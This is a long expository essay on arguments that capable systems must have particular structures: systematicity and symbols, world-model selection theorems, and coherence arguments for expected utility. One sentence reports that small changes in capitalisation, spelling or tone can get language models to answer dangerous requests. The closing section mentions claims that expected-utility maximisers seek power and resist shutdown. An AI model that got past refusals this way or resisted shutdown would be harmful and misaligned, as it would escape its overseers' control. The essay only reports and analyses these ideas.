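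The paper's conclusion also lists four options for connectionists, not two. They could do without structured representations, treat networks as implementations of symbol systems, accept structured representations but keep processes based on association, or claim only that networks carry out some mental processes, such as statistical inference. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the third option was hopeless, because association ignores structure. Smolensky also combined structure with ordinary network processing, but the processing he proposed did take account of structure.

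### Storing who chases whom in four numbers

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* represents things and roles as vectors, which are lists of numbers. To record that a thing plays a role, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid. It then adds together the grids for all the pairs of things and roles.

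Suppose dogs are (1, 2) and cats are (3, 1). Simply adding them gives (4, 3) whoever is chasing whom, so the roles matter. Let the chaser role be (0.6, 0.8) and the chased role be (0.8, −0.6), and leave the verb fixed. "Dogs chase cats" is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1.2&1.6\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2.4&-1.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first grid stores dogs as the chaser and the second stores cats as the chased. To find out who is chasing, the network multiplies the total by the chaser role:

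$$(3\times0.6-1\times0.8,\;\;2\times0.6+1\times0.8)=(1,2)$$

That is the vector for dogs. Multiplying by the chased role gives (3, 1), the vector for cats. "Cats chase dogs" produces a different grid, with rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4). Multiplying that grid by the chaser role gives (3, 1).

The answers are exact because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so asking about one role cancels out the other. *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Penn's lecture slides, notes that exact recovery is also possible under a weaker condition, that no role vector is a combination of the others. But with two numbers per role, at most two roles can meet this condition. If we add a third role (1, 0) for the place and store a park (2, 2) in it, asking for the chaser returns (2.2, 3.2) instead of (1, 2). The answers become less accurate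 as the memory fills up, instead of failing suddenly, which Smolensky counted among the memory's properties.

The method also handles the two-clause problem. The network can bind the whole grid for one clause to a "first clause" role, then bind the grid for the other to a "second clause" role. This takes eight numbers instead of four, and in this example each further level of nesting doubles the total.

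The network can also change who is chasing whom without first working out who they are. Multiplying the grid for "dogs chase cats" by

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.96&0.28\\0.28&-0.96\end{pmatrix}$$

gives the grid for "cats chase dogs" in one step. The same multiplication swaps any other pair. A classical program would find the two words and move them, but here the dog and cat vectors never appear separately. Each of the four numbers in the grid mixes information about both animals. In fact, storing (3, 2) and (−1, 1) with the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives exactly the same grid, so the numbers alone don't determine what its parts are.

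Smolensky therefore thought he had a third option, in which the network represents structure and its processes respect that structure without handling symbols one at a time.

### Whether it counts as a third option

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, denied that Smolensky had explained systematicity. In a classical system, the parts are physically present whenever the whole is, so they can affect what happens next. In Smolensky's network only the four numbers are present, so the vectors for the parts can't cause anything. Fodor and McLaughlin also required systematicity to follow from the architecture as a matter of law. Tensor-product networks don't meet this requirement, because a designer could build one that stores some combinations and not others. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, continued to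 argue against Smolensky, whose vectors, he said, "encode Classical trees".

Fodor and McLaughlin are right that the parts aren't physically there, but this weakens the original dilemma. If a classical system must have literal parts, Smolensky's network isn't classical and can't be merely implementing a classical system in the strict sense. The dilemma then holds only if the network isn't systematic. But the network stores both sentences by the same operation and can turn one into the other, so the remaining objection is that its architecture doesn't guarantee this.

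Hadley, a cognitive scientist, noted that if this analysis is correct, it's doubtful that any existing connectionist system would do better. It's worth asking whether classical systems would. Hadley observed in 1997 that one could program a classical system to be unsystematic too, and the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa developed this kind of objection at length in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003). For example, take a grammar with these rules:

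- A sentence is a hunter, then "chase", then a prey.
- The hunters are "dogs" and "foxes".
- The prey are "cats" and "rabbits".

This grammar is entirely classical, since its sentences have parts and its rules apply to any word of the right kind. But it produces "dogs chase cats" and never "cats chase dogs". Fodor and Pylyshyn got the result they wanted by assuming that "John" and "the girl" are the same kind of phrase, which can go on either side of "loves". That is true of English, and they cite evidence that children never use different phrase structures for subjects and objects. But this is an extra fact about the grammar, and they had told connectionists that stipulating the right design wasn't enough.

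So neither architecture guarantees systematicity. Classical systems may still have an advantage, since a grammar with one kind of noun phrase is simpler than one with two. That would support the claim that symbols make systematicity easy to get, but not that only symbols can provide it.

This didn't end the dispute. Niklasson and van Gelder, in *On being systematically connectionist*, knew of no major classicist who had conceded in print that a network met the challenge. McLaughlin defended the challenge again in *Systematicity redux* (2009). In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand held that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but their conclusion survives the proposed counterexamples. An incomplete list of fixes makes an argument by elimination unsound, but to refute its conclusion, someone still has to show that one of the missing fixes works.

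### Changing the training instead of the architecture

Smolensky designed his structures by hand. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether ordinary networks could learn to be systematic. Their task, SCAN, requires a network to translate about 20,000 instructions, such as "walk twice", into sequences of actions. During training the networks saw "jump" only on its own, along with many longer instructions containing other verbs. They then had to carry out instructions such as "jump twice". Networks that were nearly perfect on a random sample of instructions did very badly on this test, and the recurrent networks got about 1.2% right. At the time, these results seemed to support Fodor and Pylyshyn.

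Researchers then found several quite different fixes, which Russin and colleagues review:

| System | What changed | Accuracy on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recurrent network | Nothing | about 1.2% |
| Network with separate streams for sentence structure and word meaning | Architecture | 78.4% |
| Similar network with small changes, such as added noise | Architecture and training | 98.8% |
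| GPT-3, standard prompt | Broad pretraining | 16.7% |
| GPT-3, better prompts | Prompt | 99.7% |
| Transformer trained on many small language puzzles | Training | nearly 100% |

The table shows how many kinds of fix there were, but it isn't a ranking, because the set-ups differ (GPT-3 saw only a few examples in its prompt). Another system, which used a neural network to infer explicit rules and then ran them as a program, was also nearly perfect. It is the only one of these fixes in which the designers added an explicit symbolic component.

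The last row is Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment. They used meta-learning, which means training a network to learn new tasks quickly. Each training task was a small puzzle with its own examples and a question about a new combination of words. The examples might show what "dax" and "flug twice" mean, for instance, with enough other information to work out "dax twice". After training on many such puzzles, the network solved new ones using only the examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

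This matters for the convergence argument because the transformer's architecture, in the sense used here, stayed the same. Ordinary training had left transformers unsystematic, and training on the right tasks fixed this without adding any components. Anyone who thinks the network became a symbol system must mean that it *learned* a symbolic algorithm.

Lake and Baroni's network could handle new examples of the kinds of problem it had practised, but not completely new kinds. Russin and colleagues suggest that people, too, may generalise this way only in areas where evolution or experience has prepared them. If so, the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain is narrower than they thought. Russin and colleagues' suggestion is still a conjecture, partly because it's hard to find a task that is new to an adult.

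### What researchers have found inside language models

Researchers can investigate whether a trained network has learned a symbolic algorithm by looking at its internal activity. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how a language model continues patterns such as A-B-A when the items are arbitrary. They describe three stages. Attention heads in early layers replace the items with something like variables, based on which items match. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern using those variables, and heads in later layers look up which item the predicted variable stands for.

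That is a lot like a symbolic program, and nobody built it in by hand. It is good evidence against the view that networks have made symbols unnecessary in psychology, but much weaker evidence that networks *must* work this way, since it concerns one family of simple patterns and other networks might solve them differently.

Griffiths and colleagues also describe findings that are harder to classify. One well-studied circuit lets a model name the recipient in sentences where John and Mary go shopping and John hands over a drink. Some of its components detect the repeated name and others suppress it, which leaves "Mary". But the circuit breaks under small changes in syntax that people would hardly notice, which shouldn't happen to a rule that applied to anything with the right structure. In other experiments, researchers extracted a pattern of activity from a model that was producing antonyms,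 inserted it into a new context, and got antonyms there too. The pattern seems to stand for an operation, as a symbol might, but it is a direction in a continuous space.

The evidence from behaviour is mixed as well. In 2025 Griffiths and colleagues judged that the gap between people and networks was smaller than ever but hadn't closed. Changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone could still lead language models to answer dangerous requests they should refuse. Image generators sometimes attached properties to the wrong objects, and did worse with many attributes or rare combinations. Newer models may have fixed some of these failures. People don't always reason by form alone either. Their beliefs about the world affect whether they think an argument is valid, and the same is true of language models.

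Russin and colleagues distinguish between the claim that a successful network *could* be implementing a classical system and the claim that it *must* be, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma requires. This distinction applies to all of this evidence. Calling anything that behaves systematically "classical" would make the stronger claim true by definition, but the label would then only redescribe the behaviour that the theory was meant to explain.

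### Symbols for the problem, networks for the mechanism

Griffiths and colleagues propose keeping both symbolic systems and neural networks, as accounts of different levels in Marr's scheme. They think symbolic systems describe the problem that a mind has to solve, while neural networks give an increasingly complete account of how it solves the problem. For example, a grammar can specify what "cats chase dogs" means, but a person can understand the sentence without using that grammar, through some process that usually gives the same answer.

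One advantage of this view is that it allows for mistakes. Griffiths and colleagues report that people use shortcuts that depart from perfect rule-following, and that networks trained by meta-learning match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. These findings don't rule out a symbolic mechanism, because a symbolic program with shortcuts built in could make mistakes too. Griffiths and colleagues do establish that systematic behaviour is no longer strong evidence for a symbolic mechanism, since systems that nobody built out of symbols also show it. They leave open that networks might produce the behaviour by implementing symbols.

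They also point out, in support of the classical side, that networks have shown these abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems, including language, mathematics and computer code. Language models train on trillions of words, while estimates for a human learner are between 10 million and 100 million. A classicist can say that the models copied their systematicity from people, which doesn't explain how people got it. I think this is the best use of the 1988 demand for a mechanism today. But it's an argument about human minds, and an engineer with plenty of text can build a systematic network without answering it.

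The most developed recent defence of the classical view is *The Best Game in Town* (2023) by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum. They list six features of language-like representation, including separate constituents, roles that are independent of what fills them, and logical operators. They argue that these features tend to occur together in human perception, in infants and animals, and in automatic reasoning, so their case doesn't rely on systematicity alone. This is a better kind of argument than elimination because independent experiments can support or undermine it. But even if it is right about brains, it doesn't follow that every machine that thinks well must share the design. According to *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) by McGrath and Russin, these classicists still use the "mere implementation" objection against modern networks.

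### Finding the option that was left out

"Classical or not classical" covers every possibility, but only because "not classical" includes everything else. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was strong against networks whose representations have no parts, but those networks are only some of the non-classical systems. A useful way to find the rest is to list the requirements in the definition of Y, then drop one at a time and ask whether a system without it could still do the job.

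Dropping the requirement that the parts be physically present leads to Smolensky's grids. Dropping the requirement that symbols be digital leads to Piccinini's position in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*. He argues that some representations in the brain mirror the structure of language, but that neurons encode and process them non-digitally. He thinks neuroscience rules out the classical version. Dropping the requirement that one kind of system do all the thinking leads to the mixed option from the 1988 conclusion, with networks for some processes and symbols for others. Some of these options may fail, but a proponent of the convergence claim needs a reason to reject each one. "That's just Y again" is a reason only if the dropped requirement wasn't important.

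McGrath and Russin distinguish a strict and a loose sense of "implementation". In the strict sense, someone has specified every step of the symbolic system in advance, and the network carries out exactly those steps. In the loose sense, the network has something recognisable as, say, sentence structure, though perhaps not a kind anyone had described. They argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn use the loose sense to classify networks as implementations, then use the strict sense to dismiss them as uninformative, or "mere", implementations.

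They use chess as a comparison. If we already know the rules, we learn nothing about the game from the shapes of the pieces. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching could learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row look alike. We don't already know the rules of thought, so the details of an implementation can be evidence about what it implements.

Saying that X "merely implements Y" also concedes that X can do the job, which matters to someone choosing an AI design. Fodor and Pylyshyn said they had no principled objection to networks as implementations, though they thought networks were often an awkward way to build classical machines. The builder can therefore keep the network, but anyone checking what it represents must still examine a network. In a symbolic program they could look for the expression "dogs chase cats", but in Smolensky's network they would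 find the numbers 3, −1, 2 and 1, and would have to discover the role vectors to tell who was chasing whom.

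## Reading a necessity proof: must a capable agent contain a world model?

A selection theorem is a proof that any system performing well enough on certain tasks must have a certain internal structure. Like the proof about matching brackets, it doesn't need a list of alternatives, so it avoids the weakness in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The alignment researcher John Wentworth named these theorems in 2021 and proposed them as a research programme.

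The best-developed arguments of this kind concern world models. A world model is information that lets someone predict how actions will affect the environment. Model-free agents learn which actions work without a separate part that predicts what will happen. Model-based agents have such a part, and usually a planner that uses its predictions to choose actions. The convergence argument starts with a model-free agent that can't pursue a wide range of goals. Supposedly, every fix adds a world model, which makes the agent model-based.

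### Brooks and the robot without a map

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps checking where the chairs are doesn't need a map of the room, which would be wrong as soon as someone moved a chair. The University at Buffalo's course notes, *Brooks*, quote him as saying that representations appear only "in the eye or mind of the observer", but suggest that he may still have allowed them for language and problem-solving.

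A later review of the paper's history, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's remark that people often criticised him for advocating "absolutely no representation". He was arguing against the objective model that traditional AI researchers expected every agent to need, in which each entry matches one object in the world and each object has an entry. A robot could lack such a model and still hold some information about its surroundings, so a proof that agents need information about the world might not refute Brooks's main claim.

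### What Conant and Ashby proved

Two decades earlier, Conant and Ashby (1970) had apparently proved the opposite in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They concluded that a brain, so far as it keeps its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

In their set-up, a system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. The best regulator is the one that minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same thing happens every time.

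For the proof, suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more common outcome would make the outcomes less spread out, so this regulator wasn't the best. In any one state, then, all the actions the best regulator takes must lead to the same outcome. Always taking one of them would work equally well, so the simplest of the best regulators takes a fixed action in each state.

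Conant and Ashby call the regulator a "model" because its actions are a function of the system's states. By this definition, a heater that runs on cold days and stays off on warm ones is a model of the weather. The function can be constant, so a bolt that keeps a door shut in any wind would count as a model of the wind, although nobody could use it to predict a gust. Conant and Ashby also score regulators by the entropy of their outcomes, which doesn't measure whether those outcomes are good. A heating system that always keeps a house at 0°C scores as well as one that always keeps it at 20°C.

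The title also overstates the result. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some of the best regulators aren't models, and call these unnecessarily complex. One example is a regulator that chooses at random between two equally good actions. They also remark that "model" has so many definitions that one could seemingly make a claim like their title true "simply by adjusting the definitions". They think their own definition is substantial enough to avoid this problem, and they tell designers that model-making is now compulsory. But the proof doesn't support that advice, because a rule that assigns an action to each state predicts nothing.

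### Models that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can *interpret* any good regulator as having a model, at least in systems without randomness that change in discrete steps.

The observer first decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of successful combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer then interprets the agent's "belief" in its present state as the list of all environment states paired with that agent state in the set.

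Suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19°C and 25°C, and in normal operation its heater is on only when the room is between 19°C and 22°C. The observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19°C and 22°C. When a sensor reading turns the heater off, the attributed belief changes. Virgo and colleagues prove that such changes are always consistent, meaning that the new belief never rules out anything that the old belief, the action and the sensor reading together allow.

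The theorem is general enough to apply even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, however complicated its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which changes as the clues come in. They don't think their theorem means that designers of a regulator must start by building a model. They also point out that observers who choose different goals, or draw the boundary around the agent differently, can attribute different beliefs to the same machine, which is close to Brooks's position.

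This makes F too weak to be useful in a convergence argument. If a doorstop has a world model, an engineer learns almost nothing about how to build a workable fix from knowing that every such fix has one.

### A theorem with prediction in it

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a much more demanding definition. Their world model is a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities. A transition probability P is the chance that a particular action in one state leads to another particular state. They make these assumptions:

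- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action and never change. An agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the state exactly, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
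- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They call δ the failure rate.

The failure rate δ is relative to a perfect agent's success rate. If a perfect agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to achieve it at least 45% of the time.

The theorem is that anyone who knows such an agent's policy can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

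$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.22 at n = 11, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.52. At n = 101, the bound is about 0.07, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.37.

Greater depth can make up for poor performance. With δ = 0.9, an agent may do only a tenth as well as possible, but the bound is still 0.07 once n reaches 901. The theorem is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is nearly 0.005, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the conditions. This is a problem for using the recovered model for safety, since some of the worst accidents are rare.

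The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained, so it covers model-free agents too. It also recovers the environment's real probabilities, whereas theorems about expected utility can assign false beliefs to a consistent agent.

The range of goals is essential to the proof. Suppose an agent with one fixed goal chooses among 5 actions in each of 20 states, based only on the current state. Its choices carry at most 46 bits of information in total. The environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and 46 bits can't determine them with any precision.

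### Reading probabilities off bets

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how likely an action is to open a jammed door. The agent gets a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press L, then try the door N times and succeed *at most* k times; or
- press R, then try the door N times and succeed *more than* k times.

The agent has to try the door N times either way, and it can't affect how many tries succeed, so its first button press is simply a bet on that number. We then repeat the question with different values of k. If P = 0.3 and N = 10, these are the chances of winning:

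| k | Press L (at most k) | Press R (more than k) | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | R |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | R |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | R |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | L |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | L |

A perfect agent switches from R to L at k = 3, which suggests that the door opens about three times in ten.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a formula that also works for agents that choose partly at random. It adds up the probabilities that the agent presses R for each k from 0 to N, subtracts a half and divides by N. With 10 tries, the perfect agent presses R for k = 0, 1 and 2, so the estimate is (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With 100 tries, it switches at k = 30, and the estimate is 0.295. More tries allow finer distinctions. With 10, a perfect agent switches at k = 3 for any P between about 0.26 and 0.35, so its bets don't distinguish those values.

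The table also shows why even a bad agent's choices reveal some information. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs only a tenth of the best possible chance of winning. At k = 0 it has to press R, because L wins only 2.8% of the time and it needs at least 9.7%. At k = 1 it may press either button. At k = 5, where L wins about 95% of the time, it has to press L. So its switch must come somewhere from 1 to 5. As N grows, the range in which the agent can press the worse button and still meet its requirement becomes a smaller fraction of N.

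Each try adds two sub-goals, getting to the door and the result of the try, and the first button press adds one more. A goal with N tries therefore has depth 2N + 1, so the bounds for n = 11 and n = 101 correspond to 5 and 50 tries.

These are strange goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) points out that they test whether an agent can tell which of two events is likelier, and don't require it to move around the world intelligently. A robot could be excellent at housework but hopeless at bets on jammed doors, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues give a more natural example, a maintenance robot that has to either fix a machine or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to compare its chances of succeeding at each, though one such choice reveals much less than a series of bets.

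### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes, so the probabilities of the outcomes that could occur averaged at least 0.2. They trained the agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. The mean errors in the recovered probabilities include these:

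| Training steps | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 100 | Depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

For the agents with little training, deeper goals barely helped, presumably because those agents hadn't learned the probabilities. Additional training made a much bigger difference. Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so δ = 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The method still recovered fairly accurate models, so it may work on agents that fall well short of the theorem's conditions.

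However, the agents were model-based. Each had an explicit world model, and the experimenters recovered the probabilities without looking at it. That is a good test of the method, but it isn't evidence that model-free agents contain world models, a claim that relies entirely on the proof.

It's also unclear how far the method scales. If a binary search finds each switch among 50 tries in about six questions, recovering all 2,000 probabilities takes about 12,000 questions. Doubling the number of states to 40 quadruples that to 48,000, and a real kitchen has far more than 40 states.

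### Average performance and hidden states

Richens and colleagues' theorem requires a minimum level of performance on every goal, which real agents rarely achieve. Nayebi requires only that the agent's shortfall from the best possible performance, averaged over all the bets, is at most some number $\bar\delta$. The average error in the recovered probabilities is then at most

$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt N}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right),\qquad t_\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}},\quad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

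Here γ is how far from even odds a bet must be to count as clear-cut, and the bound holds for any γ between 0 and ½. With γ = ¼, the better side of a clear-cut bet wins at least 75% of the time, and c(γ) is ⅔. An average shortfall of 0.02 then adds 0.03 to the bound.

Extra tries don't shrink that term. Suppose an agent facing the jammed door makes the wrong bet a fifth of the time at every k. With 100 tries, Nayebi's formula gives 0.377 instead of 0.295, and with more tries the estimate approaches 0.38. Under the stricter theorem, enough depth makes up for almost any failure rate because the agent can't get the easiest bets wrong. An average allows some of those mistakes, so part of the error can remain.

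Real agents also see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the original theorem to partly hidden worlds, but describes a case in which nobody can recover the transition probabilities because every state looks the same to the agent and its best policy doesn't depend on them. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the questioner can reset the environment and bring about the same history repeatedly. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts what it will observe, even if the resets are inexact.

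Nayebi shows how much the kind of bet matters. Suppose a sealed box holds a light that is either always on or always off, and the agent has to bet before looking inside. The chance that it's on could be 0.6 or 0.9. The best answer to every yes-or-no bet about the light is the same in both cases, so a perfect record on such bets doesn't reveal which chance is right.

The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the light and taking a lottery ticket with known odds. If it prefers the light to a 55% ticket but prefers a 65% ticket to the light, it is treating the chance as between 55% and 65%. For K evenly spaced tickets, Nayebi proves that the average squared error is at most $2\bar\delta+1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average shortfall. With ten tickets, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most 0.15 for one with an average shortfall of 0.01.

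### What memory has to keep

An agent that can't see everything may have to remember. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but require opposite bets, and the right bet has a 75% chance of winning in each case. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories has to bet the same way after both, so it wins half the time on average, a third less than it could have. Nayebi's theorem generalises this result, showing that an agent that performs well on average can't often treat such histories as the same. The number of distinctions that matter determines how much memory the agent needs, much as the number of open-bracket sequences did for bracket-matchers.

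Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for agents that have to work in several environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory there in each environment.

They tested this in a small maze called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is at the upper or lower end, but in half the episodes the up and down controls are swapped. After training, an agent with no memory succeeded 19% of the time. Three agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, and an agent that was told about the swap always succeeded.

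The 19% makes memory look more important than it is, because the agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always pressing the same button for a given goal. Yamin and colleagues think the contradictory lessons at the fork kept it from settling on any choice. The agents' internal activity provides better evidence. A simple classifier used this activity to predict whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, it was right 48% of the time, as expected, since nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped. After the agents had entered an arm and come back, it was right at least 97% of the time for those with memory and 50% of the time for the one without.

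Yamin and colleagues also prove that someone can decode the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory, but this proof needs a much stronger assumption: that the memory is already good enough to predict how well each action would do on a set of extra goals that test what happens one step later. That is close to assuming the conclusion. Of the three agents with memory in ForkWorld, the one that succeeded most often (88%) had the memory that was hardest to decode. A program predicting the next position at the fork from that memory was wrong 33% of the time, compared with 17% for the agent that succeeded 75% of the time. With eight training runs per agent, the difference in success could be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that better performance made the model easier to decode.

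### What the proofs leave open

One-step goals don't force an agent to learn any transition probability. If the left button opens a door with probability 0.9 and the right button with probability 0.8, an agent that has to open it immediately presses left. It would also press left if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect record on all such goals puts no limit on any single probability. This result depends on the type of goal as well as its length. If the agent can choose between pressing a button and taking lottery tickets with known odds, its one-step choices do reveal the probabilities. Repeated tries work in the original theorem because they also make the agent compare the probability with a known value.

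More generally, to perform well, an agent needs to make only the distinctions that its tasks test. For example, an agent could do well on a million bets about doors and contain no information about windows.

The recovered model also can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi gives an example with a hidden coin. In one world, a lamp comes on if the coin lands heads, whatever the agent does. In the other, pressing a button reverses the result. The lamp comes on half the time in both worlds, whether or not the agent presses the button, so the transition probabilities are identical. Now suppose the agent didn't press it and the lamp came on. If the agent had pressed it, the lamp would still have come on in the first world but not in the second. People who ask whether an AI system caused some harm often want to know what would have happened otherwise, and a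 model recovered this way may not show it.

An agent can contain the information in a world model without having a model-based architecture, and this is the most important gap for a convergence argument. Suppose a programmer works out the best action for every goal up to some depth and every history up to some length, and stores the answers in an enormous table. Because the table always gives the best action for these cases, we could recover the transition probabilities from it. Yet it has no planner and no part that predicts anything, so it shares a model-based agent's policy but not its algorithm or architecture.

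Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. But they also conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". That follows from their assumptions if "model-free" describes an agent whose policy contains no world model. It doesn't follow if "model-free" describes a way of building or training agents, because the theorem also applies to agents trained that way and implies that the successful ones have learned a world model anyway. They have a stronger case that avoiding the difficulty of learning a world model is no longer a good reason to prefer model-free training.

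A defender of model-based design can reply that the table would be absurdly large, and that any agent small enough to build would need something more like a real predictor. That may well be true, but none of these theorems proves it, because none limits the agent's size or what training finds.

### Questions to ask of a necessity proof

A reader who meets a proof that capable systems must contain some structure can ask:

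1. Which tasks does the proof require, how well must the system do them, and does the system in question do that?
2. What does the name of the structure mean in the proof's own definitions, and what is the simplest thing that fits?
3. Is the structure among the system's parts, in its behaviour, or in an observer's description of it?
4. What does the bound come to with realistic numbers?
5. Could a design that clearly isn't the target architecture meet all the assumptions?

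Two further results in Nayebi's paper are good practice for reading proofs like this. One is that tasks that fall into separate groups force "informational modularity". The other is that tasks whose rules sometimes change force an agent to track which rules apply, using variables that resemble "functional primitives of emotion".

The definitions require much less than their names imply. The second result requires an agent to remember which rules apply whenever they reverse which bet is right. A heating system with a summer and winter switch could do that. Nayebi says his claim is about how agents are organised, not about what they feel.

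Informational modularity means that memory keeps the distinctions each group of tasks needs. With an average shortfall of 0.02 and γ = ¼, a group that makes up half the tests gets a bound of 0.12 on how often memory merges histories that need opposite bets. For a group that makes up 1% of the tests, the bound is 6, which rules nothing out because a frequency can't exceed 1. Even where the bound is small, the distinctions don't have to be stored in separate places. One memory that mixes them together, as Smolensky's grids mixed dogs with cats, would satisfy it, so the result isn't a reason to build separate modules.

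## Testing the claim that any consistent agent maximises expected utility

To maximise expected utility, an agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. According to a well-known convergence argument, any agent that doesn't do this can be led into avoidable losses. Capable agents won't accept such losses, so any successful repair to an agent's design supposedly makes it an expected-utility maximiser. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) traces the argument to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. People who use the argument often add that these maximisers will seek power and resist being shut down.

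### Draining an agent with cyclic preferences

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with A and $100. It pays $1 to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again, but only $97. After 33 rounds of these three swaps, it has A and $1.

This is a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson requires that the victim know in advance what decisions it will face and still pay for something it could have kept for free. Otherwise we could blame the loss on the victim's ignorance instead of its preferences.

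To stop the losses, the agent has to stop acting on at least one of its three preferences. For example, if it refuses to pay for the last swap, it no longer acts as though it prefers A to B. Any agent that minds losing money and meets someone who can offer these trades must therefore avoid acting on such cycles. But many agents that avoid cycles still don't maximise expected utility.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says

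A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that an agent's preferences between lotteries can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
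- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X (and otherwise Z) to a 30% chance of Y (and otherwise Z). The same goes for any other chance above zero.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then X with a small enough risk of Z is still better than Y, and Z with a small enough chance of X is still worse than Y.

For example, let $0 have utility 0 and $100 have utility 1. If an agent is indifferent between $50 for certain and a 70% chance of $100, then $50 has utility 0.7. The agent must then prefer $50 over a 60% chance of $100, and prefer an 80% chance of $100 over $50.

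The theorem doesn't mention losses, so a convergence argument based on it also has to show that breaking any of the four conditions leads to a loss. Thornley examined the theorems people cite for this and found that none of them proves it. The complete class theorem comes closest because it concerns avoidable losses, but it assumes completeness and transitivity from the start. Gustafsson gives a money pump for each condition, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. The argument therefore depends heavily on the money pump for completeness.

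### An agent that can't rank everything

Suppose A is a Fabergé egg and B is a long-lost wedding album, and the agent prefers neither to the other. It might be indifferent, or it might be unable to rank them, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. We can tell which by adding a dollar to the egg to make A+. An indifferent agent would prefer A+ to B, because the extra dollar breaks the tie. An agent with a preferential gap may still prefer neither.

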